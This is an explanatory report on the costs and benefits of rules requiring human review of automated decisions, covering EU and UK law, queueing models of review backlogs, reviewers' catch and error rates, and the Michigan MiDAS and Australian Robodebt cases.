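# Requiring a human to review every automated decision: the costs in delay, backlog and access

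## What review rules require and what their critics claim

A per-case human review rule requires a person to check or approve each automated decision before it takes effect. An automated decision is one about a person or case whose outcome a computer system determines or proposes, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan, block a card payment or refer a patient. These rules come from data-protection law, sector regulators and organisations' own policies. Critics say they slow or block automation that would help people, while defenders say they stop wrongful decisions before anyone suffers from them. A single rule can do both, so assessing it means estimating how much it does of each.

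### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job and applies online for unemployment benefit. The agency's software checks her claim against payroll records, finds that she qualifies and pays her the same day. Across the border, an agency uses the same software and kind of records and gets the same result, but an official must approve every payment. There, the claim waits nine days for an official to review and approve it, which takes six minutes, and the same sum arrives after her rent is due.

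If the payroll file has instead confused her with a namesake who still has a job, the computer immediately refuses to pay her, and she has to work out why and complain. The official across the border notices on day nine that the dates of birth do not match, and pays her. The official's review delayed her payment by nine days when her record was correct, but here it spares her a dispute that might have run for months.

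People tend to call any human involvement in automated decisions a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers at least four arrangements. In an assisted decision, an official decides using a score, summary or recommendation from the computer. In per-case human review, the computer decides, but an official must approve each decision before it reaches the claimant. Under selective review, the computer settles most claims alone and sends some to an official based on risk, the machine's uncertainty or the kind of outcome. For example, an agency might pay every approved claim at once and have officials read only the refusals. Under review on request, the computer settles every claim, and a person looks at one only if the claimant complains.

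Per-case review makes every claimant wait, including the large majority whose claims were fine. Review on request lets claimants get a first answer without that wait, but those who get a wrong answer have to find the error themselves. The line between an assisted decision and an automated one is less clear in practice than on paper. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications warned that a system may be advisory in principle while the people using it "just rubber-stamp" its advice.

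### What the laws demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Under its Article 22, people have a right not to have a computer alone decide something about them if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers decisions to award a benefit as well as decisions to refuse one, because the article does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.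 A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 therefore does not generally require officials to approve each payment. If a parliament has authorised automatic awards, with safeguards, the Monday payment is lawful. Only an organisation that fits none of the exceptions must involve a person in every significant decision.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines both readings. A prohibition binds the organisation whether or not anyone objects, while a right would let it automate freely and involve staff only for those who speak up. The EU's Court of Justice took the prohibition reading in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The judgment also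 extended the article's reach to processes that have only a nominal human at the end. As Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* explains, the court found that a credit score can itself amount to a solely automated decision when the lender relies on it heavily enough.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks the proposal's progress. The change would rewrite Article 22 as a statement of when automated decisions are lawful, and it would let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member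 states also seem to have been unconvinced, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted in March 2026 that a draft compromise among them had dropped the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the file was still before the Council and the Parliament in mid-July, with decisions due after the summer. The original wording remains in force until an amendment passes.

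Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. These systems include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), override an output and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. An organisation may act on such a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

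Article 14 also does not bind these systems yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, delayed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, so a benefits backlog in December 2026 could not be blamed on the AI Act.

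Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now fully automate most of its significant decisions, provided that it informs the person affected and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Review on request has therefore become the normal arrangement in Britain.

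A narrower ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the general rule, an agency could let a computer decide the warehouse worker's unemployment claim. A disability claim rests on medical facts, so to automate that decision the agency would need her explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The Act also lets police skip the usual safeguards where, for example, informing a suspect would prejudice an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A human therefore reviews every such case, but after the decision has taken effect.

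The key phrase in the new British rules is "meaningful human involvement", because a decision that has it is not solely automated. The Act lets ministers refine the phrase by regulation. In draft guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, asks for active rather than token involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Public Law Project, a legal charity, wanted Parliament to go further by requiring in the statute, at a minimum, that the reviewer have the competence, training and authority to change the decision and an analytical understanding of the data.

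### The critics' case

*The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) is one of two documents that state the complaint in its original form. Wallace and Castro wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, two months before the GDPR took effect. They argue that organisations adopt AI because it does work that would be slow and costly for people. European regulators had said that a token gesture would not count as human intervention, and that the reviewer needs authority and competence and should consider all the relevant data. But a more sophisticated model takes a person more time and expertise to retrace. Wallace and Castro conclude that review is most expensive for the systems that are most useful, and call the requirement "essentially a tax" on them. They predict that firms will use cruder models and less data, or give up on AI, and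 that consumers will be left with human decisions that are often less accurate and more biased. They propose that the scrutiny a decision gets should depend on how serious it is, whether a person or a machine makes it.

In Britain, the criticism came from three Conservative politicians, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, whom the prime minister had asked for ideas on regulation after Brexit. Their *Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform independent report* (2021) urged the government to remove Article 22. The taskforce argued, in passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*, that Article 22 made it "burdensome, costly and impractical" to automate routine processes, because organisations had to maintain a separate manual process for people who opted out. It also argued that the law often ruled out automated decisions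 that outperform human ones, while a reviewed decision could still be wrong, unexplainable or biased. If removal seemed too radical, the taskforce wanted the government at least to permit automated decisions and drop human review of them.

Both documents blur the distinctions between the four arrangements. Wallace and Castro first say that companies "must have humans review" certain decisions, but the provision they analyse gives customers a right to request review, so a firm pays only when customers ask. The taskforce's manual process for people who opt out is also closer to review on request than to approval of every case. The 2018 argument was a forecast based on incentives.

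Wallace and Castro make a better version of the critics' argument elsewhere in their report. They expected many companies to follow the strictest interpretation of the law because it was vague and the maximum fine was 4% of global turnover or €20 million, whichever was greater. A cautious legal department could respond to a right to review on request by having a person check every decision. The British figures are consistent with this. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and the regulator infers that the number is low partly because many systems keep some human involvement. In financial services, just 2% of automated decision-making uses were fully autonomous. The figures do not show whether lenders kept people involved because they feared the law or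 because they wanted them there anyway.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of review rules argue that a faulty automated rule quickly harms everyone it matches until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who misreads a file harms one claimant. Public Law Project calls the human in the loop a safety net, though not a panacea, and points out that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions itself cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its use of automation against benefit fraud. The charity also gives an example in which the lack of review causes delay. If a computer predicts that a claimant might be a fraud risk and suspends her Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, before anyone has looked at her case, she has to wait for an investigation without the money.

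Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review* argues that abolishing this right would shift the burden from organisations to individuals, who would have to monitor the systems that make decisions about them. Someone who has just lost her income is badly placed to check a payroll match. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs an algorithm-auditing firm, told Computer Weekly that oversight is mainly about accountability and liability, because the human reviewer represents the organisation accountable for the decision. On this view, a reviewer who rarely changes a decision may still be worth having, because an identifiable person has signed it.

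These arguments prevailed in 2022. The Law Gazette reported that the government dropped a proposal to remove Article 22 outright after the vast majority of consultation respondents opposed it. The change made in 2025 was milder than outright removal.

Some of the defenders' evidence, however, supports testing systems before launch instead. Public Law Project cites two cases that show a system can discriminate without using sensitive data: the algorithm that downgraded the A-level results of disadvantaged English students in 2020, and SyRI, a Dutch system whose flags led officials to the homes of innocent migrants. But a bias against a whole group of schools shows up in the totals, and a reviewer who reads one student's grade at a time could easily miss it. In the Dutch case, people were already acting on the system's output. Testing might have done more than human review in both cases.

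### Three costs, and what a backlog proves

Critics use the word "burden" to cover delay, reviewers' wages and lost access, which affect different people. Delay affects the claimant, who waits nine days for money she was already owed. The agency or firm pays the reviewers' wages, and so taxpayers and customers do too. Lost access affects people who never get a service because review makes it too slow, too expensive or unavailable where they live. An organisation can reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. Hiring enough reviewers shortens the wait but raises the wage bill. An organisation that will neither pay for reviewers nor let customers wait may never launch the service, which is the outcome Wallace and Castro feared most.

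Wages are the easiest of the three to estimate, because they are the minutes per case multiplied by the number of cases and the reviewer's hourly cost. DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), the British government's impact assessment, makes this calculation for electronic registers of births and deaths. Senior registrars used to certify every entry; under the reform they would check a 20% sample, spending about a minute on each entry. The central estimate is £1.7 million over ten years, which is small for a national register. A reviewer who must consider all the relevant data in a loan file needs far longer than a minute, so the wage cost per file would be much higher. Estimates rarely put a price on delay or lost access. The ICO cites a saving of £4.7 million a year from the British reform, but that figure covers businesses' spending on legal advice and excludes reviewers' time and the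 time people spend waiting.

A backlog, meaning cases that have arrived and are still waiting for a decision, is weak evidence by itself that a review rule causes delay, though it is the evidence critics cite most readily. Claims also pile up when a recession puts more people out of work, an agency cuts staff, an employer is slow to confirm a dismissal, applicants send incomplete forms or an old computer system fails. An agency with a review rule may face all of these at once. To attribute the delay to the rule, one needs to know how long finished machine decisions waited for a reviewer, and preferably how long similar claims took where no reviewer had to approve them. If the warehouse worker's file spent eight of its nine days waiting for her former employer to answer a letter, abolishing the official's approval would have shortened her wait by one day.

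The absence of a backlog is just as hard to interpret. Officials can keep a list short by approving claims without looking at them, which spares claimants the delay but gives them no protection. There is also no backlog when a firm decides not to offer a service.

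## How a review step turns into a queue

The official who approved the warehouse worker's claim spent six minutes on it, but the claim took nine days. Most review delay is time a file spends waiting while the reviewer works on other files. The wait depends partly on how long reviews take, but mostly on how close the reviewers are to full load. So an office can run smoothly for years and then build up a serious backlog after claims rise by a few per cent.

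### Why waits climb before reviewers are full

A reviewer whose reviews average 15 minutes can finish four an hour. If a case arrived exactly every 15 minutes and every review took exactly 15 minutes, she could work continuously and nobody would wait. But real cases arrive irregularly. One might arrive in the first hour and seven in the next, and she cannot use the quiet hour to get ahead because the later cases have not arrived yet.

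A reviewer can clear a queue only in the time she has left after handling incoming cases. Her utilisation is the share of her available time that those cases take up. At 80% utilisation, she has 12 spare minutes an hour. If four extra cases arrive at once, which is an hour's work, she needs about five hours to catch up. At 95%, she has three spare minutes an hour and needs 20 hours. At 99%, she has 36 seconds an hour and needs 100 hours, by which time more bunches of cases have probably arrived.

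Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out the average wait in such a queue in the early 1930s. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply their formula to people who check the output of AI systems:

mean wait = utilisation/(1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

The wait runs from a case's arrival until the reviewer opens it. The term c² is the squared variation of review times: their variance divided by the square of their mean. If c² is 1, the standard deviation of review times equals their average, and the middle factor is simply 1. For one reviewer and 15-minute reviews, the formula then gives these waits:

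| Utilisation | Cases per eight-hour day | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.6 | 60 minutes | 3 |
| 95% | 30.4 | 285 minutes | 18 |
| 99% | 31.7 | 1,485 minutes (about 25 hours) | 98 |

These waits are in working hours, so the last one is about three days in an office open eight hours a day. Six extra cases a day lengthen the wait from one hour to that.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary, which the middle factor captures. If every review lasted exactly 15 minutes, c² would be zero and all three waits would halve. If most files took five minutes and a few took half a day, c² would be well above 1. Long reviews add disproportionately to waits because they delay every case behind them and because a new case is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one.

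The formula assumes that cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. When cases arrive in bunches, Bartolucci and Vivo use an approximation by John Kingman, which replaces the 1 in the middle factor with the squared variation of the gaps between arrivals. If that figure is 3, the wait at 80% utilisation doubles to two hours. Benefit claims arrive in bunches after a factory closes, and driverless cars sent bunches of requests to remote staff during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. Having several reviewers share one queue shortens waits, because a long file then occupies only one of them. Waits still rise steeply, but at a utilisation closer to 100%.

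### What a surge leaves behind

The formula applies to a queue with a stable average. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog keeps growing, and simple arithmetic gives a better estimate. Suppose an agency's reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day, and a recession brings 1,200 a day for 30 days. The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 6,000. If arrivals then fall to 900 a day, the reviewers can work through only 100 old cases a day, so they need 60 more days to clear the backlog.

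The total delay is the sum of the cases waiting on each day. The backlog averages 3,000 over those 90 days, for a total of 270,000 case-days, of which 180,000 fall after the surge ends. On day 60, arrivals are below capacity, but 3,000 people are still waiting. If arrivals had fallen only to 950 a day, clearing the backlog would have taken 120 days, and at 1,000 a day it would never have shrunk.

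The recession caused this surge, but software that paid valid claims without human approval would have had no backlog, because a computer can usually handle 1,200 claims a day as easily as 900.

### Faster drafts, longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo show how having AI do more of the preparation, so that the reviewer only checks a draft, can backfire. In their illustration, a task done by hand takes an hour on average and varies little, with a c² of 0.10. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour checking each draft. In 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error that later requires rework, which takes about two hours and 20 minutes on average. Mean human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51, but c² rises to 1.25 because most tasks are now short and a few are very long.

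If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI gives the shorter wait once the manual team is more than about 76% loaded. At 90%, it cuts the wait from about five hours to about three, because saving nine minutes per task then shortens the wait more than the added unpredictability lengthens it.

The effect in the quieter team is small. The wait excludes the time the reviewer spends on the task. With that time included, both routes take about 93 minutes when a task arrives every two hours. The AI saves 15% of the labour, but the person waiting is served no sooner.

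However quickly AI drafts the work, it helps an overloaded team only if checking and expected rework take less human time than doing the task by hand. With the same figures and demand 10% above what the team can handle manually, at least 61% of tasks would have to go through the AI route before the queue stopped growing. With demand 18% above, the queue would grow even if every task went that way. A manager can also miscalculate by leaving out rework done elsewhere. If a wrongly refused claimant appeals to a tribunal, the tribunal's work is missing from the review team's figures, which then look better than they should.

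Bartolucci and Vivo's other result concerns the reviewers' behaviour. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the damage from a missed error will skip drafts that look safe enough. In the model, she checks a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds

cost of an hour's review time / (errors found per hour of checking × loss from a missed error)

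where "errors found per hour" is the rate at which checking reduces the remaining risk. A longer queue makes her time more costly and so raises the bar. She also spends less time on the drafts that she does check. In one worked case, a riskier mix of drafts lengthens the queue, and the bar rises from about 11% to 33%, so she waves through more doubtful drafts just when there are more of them. This looks like automation bias, but in the model it is a rational response to the queue.

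These results come from theory and simulation, with parameters that the two researchers chose for illustration, but they point to a difficulty for per-case review. Requiring a signature on every file is much easier than requiring ten minutes' thought before each signature. If the agency enforces the ten minutes, reviewers can no longer shorten the queue by skimming, so claimants wait longer.

### Putting a price on the queue

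Research on when a machine should hand a case to a person has usually assumed that every review has the same fixed cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), for example, makes this assumption when it calculates how low the cost must be for review to be worthwhile on 15 public datasets. The assumption suits a firm that can buy as many reviews as it likes. When the review team is fixed, each review delays the others in the queue, only slightly at quiet times but a great deal during a surge. Several models published since 2024 therefore increase the cost of a review as the queue grows.

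Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, consider social media, where there are too many posts for people to review them all. In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms commonly send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds, regardless of how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm of relying on the machine's decision for as long as people might see the post, suitably weighted, is greater than the delay that one more review would cause. They estimate that delay by counting the similar posts already waiting.

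They prove that this rule comes close to the best achievable result, whereas leaving everything to the machine or sending everything to people can do far worse. Simulations support the rule. But they assume reviewers always judge correctly, and in their model the machine makes a provisional decision about each post immediately. A claimant under per-case review gets no provisional payment, so each day in the queue harms her more than it would harm someone whose post stays up.

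In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) use the "shadow price" of reviewers' time to mean the delay that one more case imposes on the others. A case goes to a person if the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the labour cost of a review plus this shadow price. In their simulation, the expected error cost is 50 times the square of a risk score between 0 and 1, and a review costs 2. With a shadow price of zero, a person would review every case that scores 0.2 or more. If a backlog pushed the shadow price up to 6, the threshold would rise to 0.4. If the machine then deteriorated so that its errors cost twice as much, the threshold would fall to about 0.28, provided the shadow price stayed the same. In practice the shadow price would probably rise, since a failing machine creates more work for reviewers, and the proof that the threshold falls assumes that the added danger outweighs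 this rise.

The most useful result for a manager is that no choice of threshold will help if there are more cases too risky to leave to the machine than the reviewers can handle. The organisation must then hire, turn cases away or accept errors it had ruled out. When the law requires a human to review every case, all cases count as too risky to leave to the machine.

The simulation itself is weak evidence. Wang and Rachev report that their policy reduces cost by 55% compared with a fixed threshold, but under the fixed threshold the five reviewers had on average only 0.22 cases between them, so they were mostly idle while the machine made serious errors. Much of the reduction probably comes from giving work to reviewers whom a badly set threshold had left idle. The stated capacity of 7.5 cases a minute also does not match five reviewers handling 1.2 each, which comes to 6.

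Two studies have tested queueing models on real text, though they simulated the reviewers and the queues. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) has a small language model answer medical exam questions or pass them to simulated experts who are always correct. Across 50,000 questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when new questions arrived before the experts had answered the previous ones, and no difference otherwise. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, built a moderation queue from online comments, in which AI classifiers marked comments that looked toxic as urgent. The classifiers made mistakes, so a policy that trusted their labels put some comments in the wrong place in the queue. Correcting for the known error rates closed about 30% of the performance gap between that policy and one with perfect labels.

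*SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, counts review as too late if the average wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. If no operator is free in time, the system must refuse the action by default. That is sensible when an AI agent tries to delete a database, but it would deny payment to someone waiting for unemployment benefit, which is the harm that review is supposed to prevent.

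### A software company runs out of reviewers

The best field evidence comes from software, where programmers commonly have a colleague review a change before it goes live. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, and they did it in ten months. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

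Reviews that included a written comment slowed down. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with such a review took about 63 hours or more from the first saved work to final approval. That threshold peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, the threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. It fell because the company let more changes skip human review, not because it reviewed faster. The share of changes that any person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

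Among the changes that humans still reviewed, the share that received a reviewer's comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the data do not show how long anyone looked.

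He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in bug fixes soon after a change made with AI. The lost human reviews may have been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers may have replaced them well. The damage may also take longer to appear than the study could follow, and neither measure captures outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study covered only one company, which was keen on AI and was not chosen at random.

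Public code shows a similar but messier pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few very active accounts produce it. Among the heaviest users of AI, the rate fell below 30%.

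The software company could drop reviews because no law required them. A benefits agency legally required to review every case would have to hire more reviewers or let the queue grow, unless its officials quietly approved claims without reading them.

### What a manager can change

Hiring reviewers early reduces delay more than hiring them later. In the surge example, one-tenth more capacity from the first day would have halved the peak backlog and cut the total delay from 270,000 case-days to 67,500. Adding the same people on day 31 would have cut it only to 180,000. But trained reviewers are hard to find at short notice, and those hired in advance will be visibly idle some of the time, which makes their budget hard to defend. Small teams also need proportionally more spare capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) draws on a staffing rule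 by Halfin and Whitt, under which the spare capacity a team needs grows with the square root of its workload. If a team with enough work for 25 reviewers needs five extra, a team with enough work for 400 needs only about 20.

Reviewers' other duties also matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where staff supervised chats that an AI was handling. Staff who only supervise may improve the service in those chats, but the work may also wear them out and erode their skills. Staff who also handled their own chats avoided some of this harm. Customers who were already upset gave lower ratings when a person stepped in too late.

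Shortening each review has a large effect on waiting times because it reduces both the reviewer's load and the time each case takes. For the single reviewer at 95% utilisation, cutting reviews from 15 minutes to 12 reduces the average wait from 285 minutes to 38. But if the shorter reviews miss one more error in every 20 cases, and each error takes an hour to fix, the average time per case returns to 15 minutes, and the wait is longer than it was originally because the time per case varies more. Liability also affects the pace. In the medical model, doctors either quickly confirm the AI's suggestion or make their own diagnosis, and their contract influences which they prefer. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, 79% used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing. That may save time, but reviewers who rely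 on AI summaries are a less independent check on automated work.

The cheapest way to shorten the queue is to send fewer cases to people. If the same reviewer sees 16% fewer cases, her utilisation falls from 95% to 80% and the wait for the rest falls from 285 minutes to 60. This works only if the law allows selective review and the machine's risk scores are good enough to pick out the right 16%. Fraudsters may also learn what the system lets through and keep their claims just below the threshold, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding some random checks.

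The remaining option is to change the order in which reviewers take cases. This needs no new staff and no change in the law, but it does not reduce the amount of work, so shortening the wait for some claimants lengthens it for others. Suppose 500 of the daily cases in the surge example are urgent, and reviewers take those first. The urgent claimants get an answer the same day. The backlog still reaches 6,000, all of it non-urgent cases, and a claimant who joins it at the peak waits 12 days rather than six.

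## What human reviewers catch and what they add

A reviewer's approval is worth waiting for only if she notices when the software is wrong. Her catch rate is the share of the software's errors that she finds and corrects. Her spoil rate is the share of its correct decisions that she changes to wrong ones. Because most of the software's decisions are usually correct, even a low spoil rate can add as many errors as a good catch rate removes.

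### Corrections and new mistakes

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 of them. If her spoil rate is 2%, she also turns 19 of the 950 correct decisions into wrong ones. Her 49 changes reduce the number of errors by 11. The table shows the results for other figures.

| Machine errors per 1,000 | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net result |
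|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 11 fewer errors |
| 20 | 60% | 2% | 12 | 20 | 8 more errors |
| 50 | 60% | 5% | 30 | 48 | 18 more errors |
| 50 | 10% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 fewer errors |

In the second row the software has improved and the reviewer is as good as before, but she now does more harm than good. Review reduces the number of errors only if

machine's error rate > spoil rate / (catch rate + spoil rate)

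A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 2% of correct ones reduces the total number of errors only if the automated system's error rate is above about 3.2%. This threshold gives every error equal weight. Refusing a benefit to someone who needs it usually does more harm than paying someone who doesn't qualify, so a reviewer who mainly corrects refusals might be worth having even when the error rate is below the threshold.

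An agency can't work out either rate from its own records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a log of acceptances and rejections looks the same whether the reviewer thought about each case or rubber-stamped it. Measuring the rates requires cases with known right answers, such as old cases that the agency has already settled and slips in among the new ones. For some decisions, such as whether a hiring choice was fair, people dispute the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to prove that a machine has unduly swayed a reviewer.

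### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to flag claimants for suspected fraud and set their penalties, in many cases with no official involved. The agency later re-examined a first batch of 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). That figure is often quoted too broadly. For example, *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nearly 40,000 applicants.

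The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, and published its final count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal rates therefore measure how often people were wrongly accused of fraud, though many of them did owe money.

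Part of the 41-point gap may have causes other than human review, because the agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator. Its count also leaves out people whom investigators cleared at the time, so nobody can calculate from it what share of errors the investigators caught. They may have caught many before these findings became final.

Even so, 44% is a high reversal rate for findings that staff had handled. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published halfway through this part of the review, gives the agency's reasons. In 72% of the reversals up to then, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. If someone worked in April and May and claimed benefit in June, averaging made it look as if she had been earning in June too. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.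 An investigator who applied the agency's rule would have confirmed such a finding however carefully she read the file.

Since August 2015, only staff have been allowed to make fraud findings, but in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer described daily calls from people with problems like those before the change. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people whom MiDAS had falsely accused, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

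### What Australian officials had checked before Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, which began with pilots in 2015 and relied on averaged income until November 2019. A Royal Commission reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes how officials checked for overpayments before Robodebt. The welfare department compared tax records with the income that recipients had declared, and each year it picked out about 20,000 files where an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to give details of what it had paid. The department demanded money back only after this process.

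Under Robodebt, the department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period the employer had given, often the full year. It did this unless the recipient went online and supplied better information. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefit in the second half. Averaging gave him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing, so he would appear to owe money. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. At the scheme's height, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year.

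The Robodebt Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes its finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying the debts. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people and puts the cost at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025.

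A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the report's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. But the department also ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff handled the cases and still raised debts from the tax data if the recipient did not respond. The system before Robodebt had protected people because officers collected evidence from employers. In the terms used here, those were assisted decisions, and having someone sign off each averaged debt would have been a poor substitute. The commission seems to have recognised this. On automation, its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a clear way to seek review, plain explanations and published rules that outside experts can examine. It also recommends that the government consider a body to audit automated systems, but does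 not recommend that a person approve every decision.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty of them, all laws or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight achieves its aims, and that those who did mention research usually expressed doubts. His evidence on how well reviewers perform comes from other people's experiments, the vast majority of which suggest that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask.

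*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which predates current models and shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

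So the very experienced readers had a catch rate of 46% and a spoil rate of 18%. By the formula above, they would improve on the machine only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time, and the inexperienced readers only if it was wrong about half the time. A real product would probably be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The researchers also simulated the AI, so the figures show how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine, and may not apply in a clinic.

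*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. An agency therefore can't estimate how often a reviewer will catch the machine's errors from how well she decides cases by herself. It has to test her with the machine's answer on the screen.

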